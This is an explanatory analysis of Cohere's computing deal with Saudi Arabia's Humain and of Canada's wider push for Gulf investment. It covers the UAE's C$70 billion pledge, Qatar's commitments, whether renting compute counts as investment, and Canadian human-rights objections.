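
The investment treaty could matter more to future investors. Treaties of this kind typically require a government to compensate foreign investors if it seizes their property, and often let investors take disputes to international arbitration instead of local courts. Canada and Saudi Arabia described the talks as "ongoing" in their joint statement. bne IntelliNews' *Saudi Arabia, Canada launch investment treaty talks as Carney visits Jeddah* (2026) reported that the two countries had agreed to open negotiations, but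 they had already done so in Ottawa. Sidhu said a free trade agreement might follow.

Two documents on the Prime Minister of Canada's website give different deadlines for the treaty. The release gives the end of 2027, while the joint statement gives early 2027. Carney told reporters he was aiming for the first quarter, so the earlier date is more likely to be the real target. That would be before Cohere's machines are due. The treaty might still do little for Cohere, because a company that only rents computers owns almost nothing in Saudi Arabia that a government could seize.

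The joint statement puts trade between the two countries at more than $20 billion since 2020. If that is a running total for about six and a half years, it averages roughly $3 billion a year. The statement gives no figure for investment in either direction.

### What the UAE and Qatar promised

The UAE made by far the largest Gulf investment promise to Canada. During a visit to Abu Dhabi in November 2025, Prime Minister Carney welcomed the UAE's "historic decision to invest $70 billion" in Canadian dollars (US$50 billion). But the UAE would invest "up to" that amount in energy, AI, logistics, mining and other industries, according to Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Under the directives of the UAE President, Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed*. Canada's announcement set no timetable, and Semafor's *UAE pledges $50B investment into Canada AI, energy* (2025) reported that Emirati funds had not yet started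 looking for deals.

The pledge is large next to what the Emiratis already own in Canada. The Government of Canada's *Canada deepens bilateral and trade ties with United Arab Emirates* (2025) put the UAE's direct investment there at C$8.8 billion at the end of 2024, a total built up over the years. The UAE would have to invest another eight times that amount to fulfil its pledge.

Progress since then has been slow:

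- **June 2026:** Abu Dhabi's state oil company, ADNOC, was still "exploring opportunities" in Canadian gas, according to BNN Bloomberg's *UAE’s state energy giant is eyeing Canadian LNG* (2026).
- **Early July:** The Financial Times reported that Canada's Major Projects Office had told a delegation of Emirati investors that no project was ready for their money. The UAE's trade minister, Thani bin Ahmed Al Zeyoudi, rejected that account later in the month and promised an ADNOC announcement soon, as Smith (2026), in *United Arab Emirates to invest in Canadian energy sector ‘very soon’*, reported.
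- **27 October:** Canada and the UAE signed a free trade agreement, and Carney's office claimed "significant progress" on the C$70 billion. Its evidence included a memorandum between the Emirati ports company DP World and two Canadian transport groups, and a cooperation arrangement with the renewable energy company Masdar, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches new Strategic Partnership with the UAE, welcoming landmark* (2026). Both set up ways of working together, and the release attaches no sum to either.
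- **25 November:** Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, said deals in critical minerals, energy and AI were in the pipeline, according to Rahman (2026), in *Canadian Finance Minister says his country and the UAE are 'open for*.

Neither government appears to have published how much of the C$70 billion the UAE has spent. A year after the pledge, Champagne was still talking about future deals, so the UAE has probably spent only a small part of it.

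Qatar's promise is harder to measure. In January 2026 Carney said in Doha that Qatar had committed to "significant" investments in major Canadian building projects, according to Global News' *Qatar to invest in Canada’s major building projects, Carney says* (2026). The two countries also planned to finalise an investment treaty. Arab News' *Canada deepens investment ties with Qatar, expands economic engagement with Egypt* reported that they signed memorandums on economic cooperation, information technology and security for the football World Cup.

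| Country | Promise to invest in Canada | Known progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | Up to C$70 billion, November 2025 | Investment treaty and trade agreement signed; total spent not public |
| Qatar | "Significant", January 2026 | Memorandums signed; total spent not public |
| Saudi Arabia | None announced with the Cohere deal | Investment treaty under negotiation |

Before Canada's investment summit in Toronto in September 2026, the Prime Minister counted C$97 billion in foreign investment commitments over the previous year. If that total includes the full Emirati pledge, which Abu Dhabi had described as a maximum, the pledge accounts for 72% of it.

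### Why Canada is looking to the Gulf

Canada sells most of its exports to the United States, and President Donald Trump has imposed tariffs on Canadian goods and threatened the two countries' trade agreement with Mexico. Carney wants to double exports to other countries within a decade and attract C$1 trillion of new investment in five years. Gulf governments can help with the investment goal because their state funds hold trillions of dollars and can commit large sums without persuading private shareholders.

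The Cohere deal does little directly to raise Canada's exports or bring in capital. If Cohere rents computing from Humain, Canada is importing a service. Cohere would add to Canadian exports only by selling software or model development to Saudi customers.

The deal fits somewhat better with the broader aim of depending less on American companies, because Humain would give Cohere a large supplier from another country, though the chips would still need US permission.

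### Does the deal count as investment?

Economists usually call a purchase foreign direct investment when the buyer gets a lasting stake in a business abroad, customarily at least 10% of the votes. Smaller shareholdings are portfolio investment. Rent is neither, so a Canadian company that leases an office in Paris is a customer of its French landlord, and the lease is not French investment in Canada.

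Cohere is most likely paying Humain for computing, which would send money from Canada to Saudi Arabia. This can't be confirmed because the companies withheld the financial terms. Humain might also pay Cohere for its work on the joint models, or charge it less for computing in return. The table shows how each arrangement would count.

| Possible arrangement | Direction of the money | What it would be |
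|---|---|---|
| Cohere rents computing | Canada to Saudi Arabia | A Canadian import of services |
| Humain pays for model development or licences | Saudi Arabia to Canada | A Canadian export of services |
| Cohere buys GPUs and keeps them at Humain's site | Canada to the chip supplier | Possibly Canadian investment in Saudi Arabia |
| Humain buys shares in Cohere | Saudi Arabia to Canada | Saudi investment in Canada |

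Humain will also spend heavily on the site, but a Saudi company building in Saudi Arabia is investing at home.

The deal would be Gulf investment in Canada in the usual sense only if it included a purchase of Cohere shares, and neither company has disclosed one. Aramco's venture fund owns a stake in Cohere, probably a small one, but bought it before this agreement. Canada's government is investing up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, so some public money could indirectly flow from Canada to Saudi Arabia as rent paid to a Saudi state company.

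The deal could account for substantial trade between Canada and Saudi Arabia. At the market rates used earlier, rent for the full 50 MW would be about $500 million a year, or about a sixth of the two countries' average yearly trade since 2020. Cohere may be paying much less than market rates, or renting only part of the capacity.

The claim in The National is easier to defend if "investment ties" includes Canadian money going to the Gulf. Prime Minister Carney said in Jeddah that Champagne intended to lead a delegation of Canadian pension funds, with C$2 trillion in capital, to look for opportunities in Saudi Arabia. The release on the visit lists AI among the sectors they would consider. If one of those funds put money into a Humain data centre, that would be Canadian investment in the kingdom, but it would be a separate decision from the Cohere agreement. The funds have announced no such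 investment in connection with Cohere.

### How the deal could still deepen ties

A large computing contract can bring two countries closer even if neither side buys shares. Cohere's engineers would work with Humain's for years, and the two companies would have joint models to maintain and sell. Cohere would also learn how Saudi contracts, permits and courts work in practice, which could help other Canadian companies decide whether to invest. Companies often buy a stake in a business after being its customer or supplier.

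The deal could plausibly lead to Saudi investment in Canada. Humain's planned venture fund favours companies that use Saudi data centres, so Cohere could become a candidate once its machines are running. The governments' AI memorandum also mentions "joint investment opportunities". Carney said in Jeddah that PIF, Humain's majority owner, would attend the Toronto summit, and Desai and Fenton reported that PIF officials were there in September. PIF could invest far more than Humain, but its attendance does not commit it to investing.

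Saudi ministers have encouraged hopes of closer investment ties. Investment Minister Fahad Al-Saif said during Carney's visit that Saudi investors offer "patient capital", money that can wait a long time for a return, but he did not announce a sum for Canada. Thomas Juneau, a University of Ottawa professor who studies the region, told The Canadian Press that the kingdom was willing to deepen relations, "but we are not high on their priority list".

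Saudi Arabia's 2018 dispute with Canada suggests how well the new ties might hold. Saudi Arabia suspended new business with Canada but left some existing trade alone. If it did the same in another dispute, Cohere might keep the machines it was already using but lose the chance to expand beyond 50 MW. Much would depend on timing, because the deal would still be only a plan before late 2027. Cohere could not count on keeping its existing machines, however, because in 2018 Saudi Arabia also recalled students who were already in Canada.

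### Objections in Canada

Canadian critics have objected to the wider relationship more than to this deal. The Canadian Press began its report on Carney's arrival by saying that Saudi Arabia's "notorious human rights record is only getting worse". It also recalled years of controversy over Canadian sales of armoured vehicles to the kingdom. Critics also often cite the 2018 killing of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. US intelligence concluded that Mohammed bin Salman, who chairs Humain, had probably approved the operation, but Saudi Arabia denies that he did.

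In The Breach, a left-wing Canadian publication, Desai and Fenton argue more broadly that Gulf investment won't benefit ordinary Canadians but will enrich authoritarian rulers and shield them from accountability for abuses, including Saudi attacks on food, water and health facilities in Yemen. They point out that the Toronto summit took place at the Four Seasons, a hotel run by a Canadian company that a Saudi prince partly owns.

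Their economic argument applies differently to Cohere, because the deal brings no announced Saudi capital into Canada. A critic could instead complain that Canadian money will go to a Saudi state company. Their argument about accountability applies more directly, because Humain gains a respected foreign customer and the crown prince gains evidence that Western companies will work with a business he chairs.

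The UAE has drawn similar criticism. When Carney visited Abu Dhabi in 2025, concern was growing that the UAE was fuelling ethnic violence in Sudan, according to paNOW's *Carney signs UAE investment pact, launches trade talks during Abu Dhabi visit* (2025).

Carney replied to the critics while in Jeddah. "Lecturing countries from afar is an ineffective strategy," he said, adding that engagement did not mean agreeing with everything a country does. He said he had raised a case with Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdogan, earlier that week, and that Erdogan had responded favourably because the two had met in person. Foreign Affairs Minister Anita Anand said she had raised human rights and consular cases with the Saudis. Nelson Wiseman, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, defended the approach as realistic about what preaching to authoritarian leaders can achieve.

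The 2018 rift partly supports Carney's argument, since public criticism disrupted Canada's relations with Saudi Arabia for five years. But his example came from Turkey, a NATO ally, and he did not report a comparable result in Saudi Arabia. The joint statement with the crown prince does not mention human rights. Outsiders can't judge what Anand achieved in private unless she or the Saudis say more, or the kingdom releases someone whose case she raised.

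The Cohere deal could also make it harder for Canada to criticise Saudi Arabia in public. Once a leading Canadian AI company trains its models on Saudi machines, Ottawa has more to lose from another quarrel with Riyadh. Saudi Arabia would lose too if it cut off Cohere, because this would show every other foreign customer that access to Humain's computers depends on politics. That risk to Humain's business may protect Cohere better than an investment treaty would. AI raises more specific concerns about surveillance than mining or railways do, but these played little part in the Canadian debate over Carney's visit.
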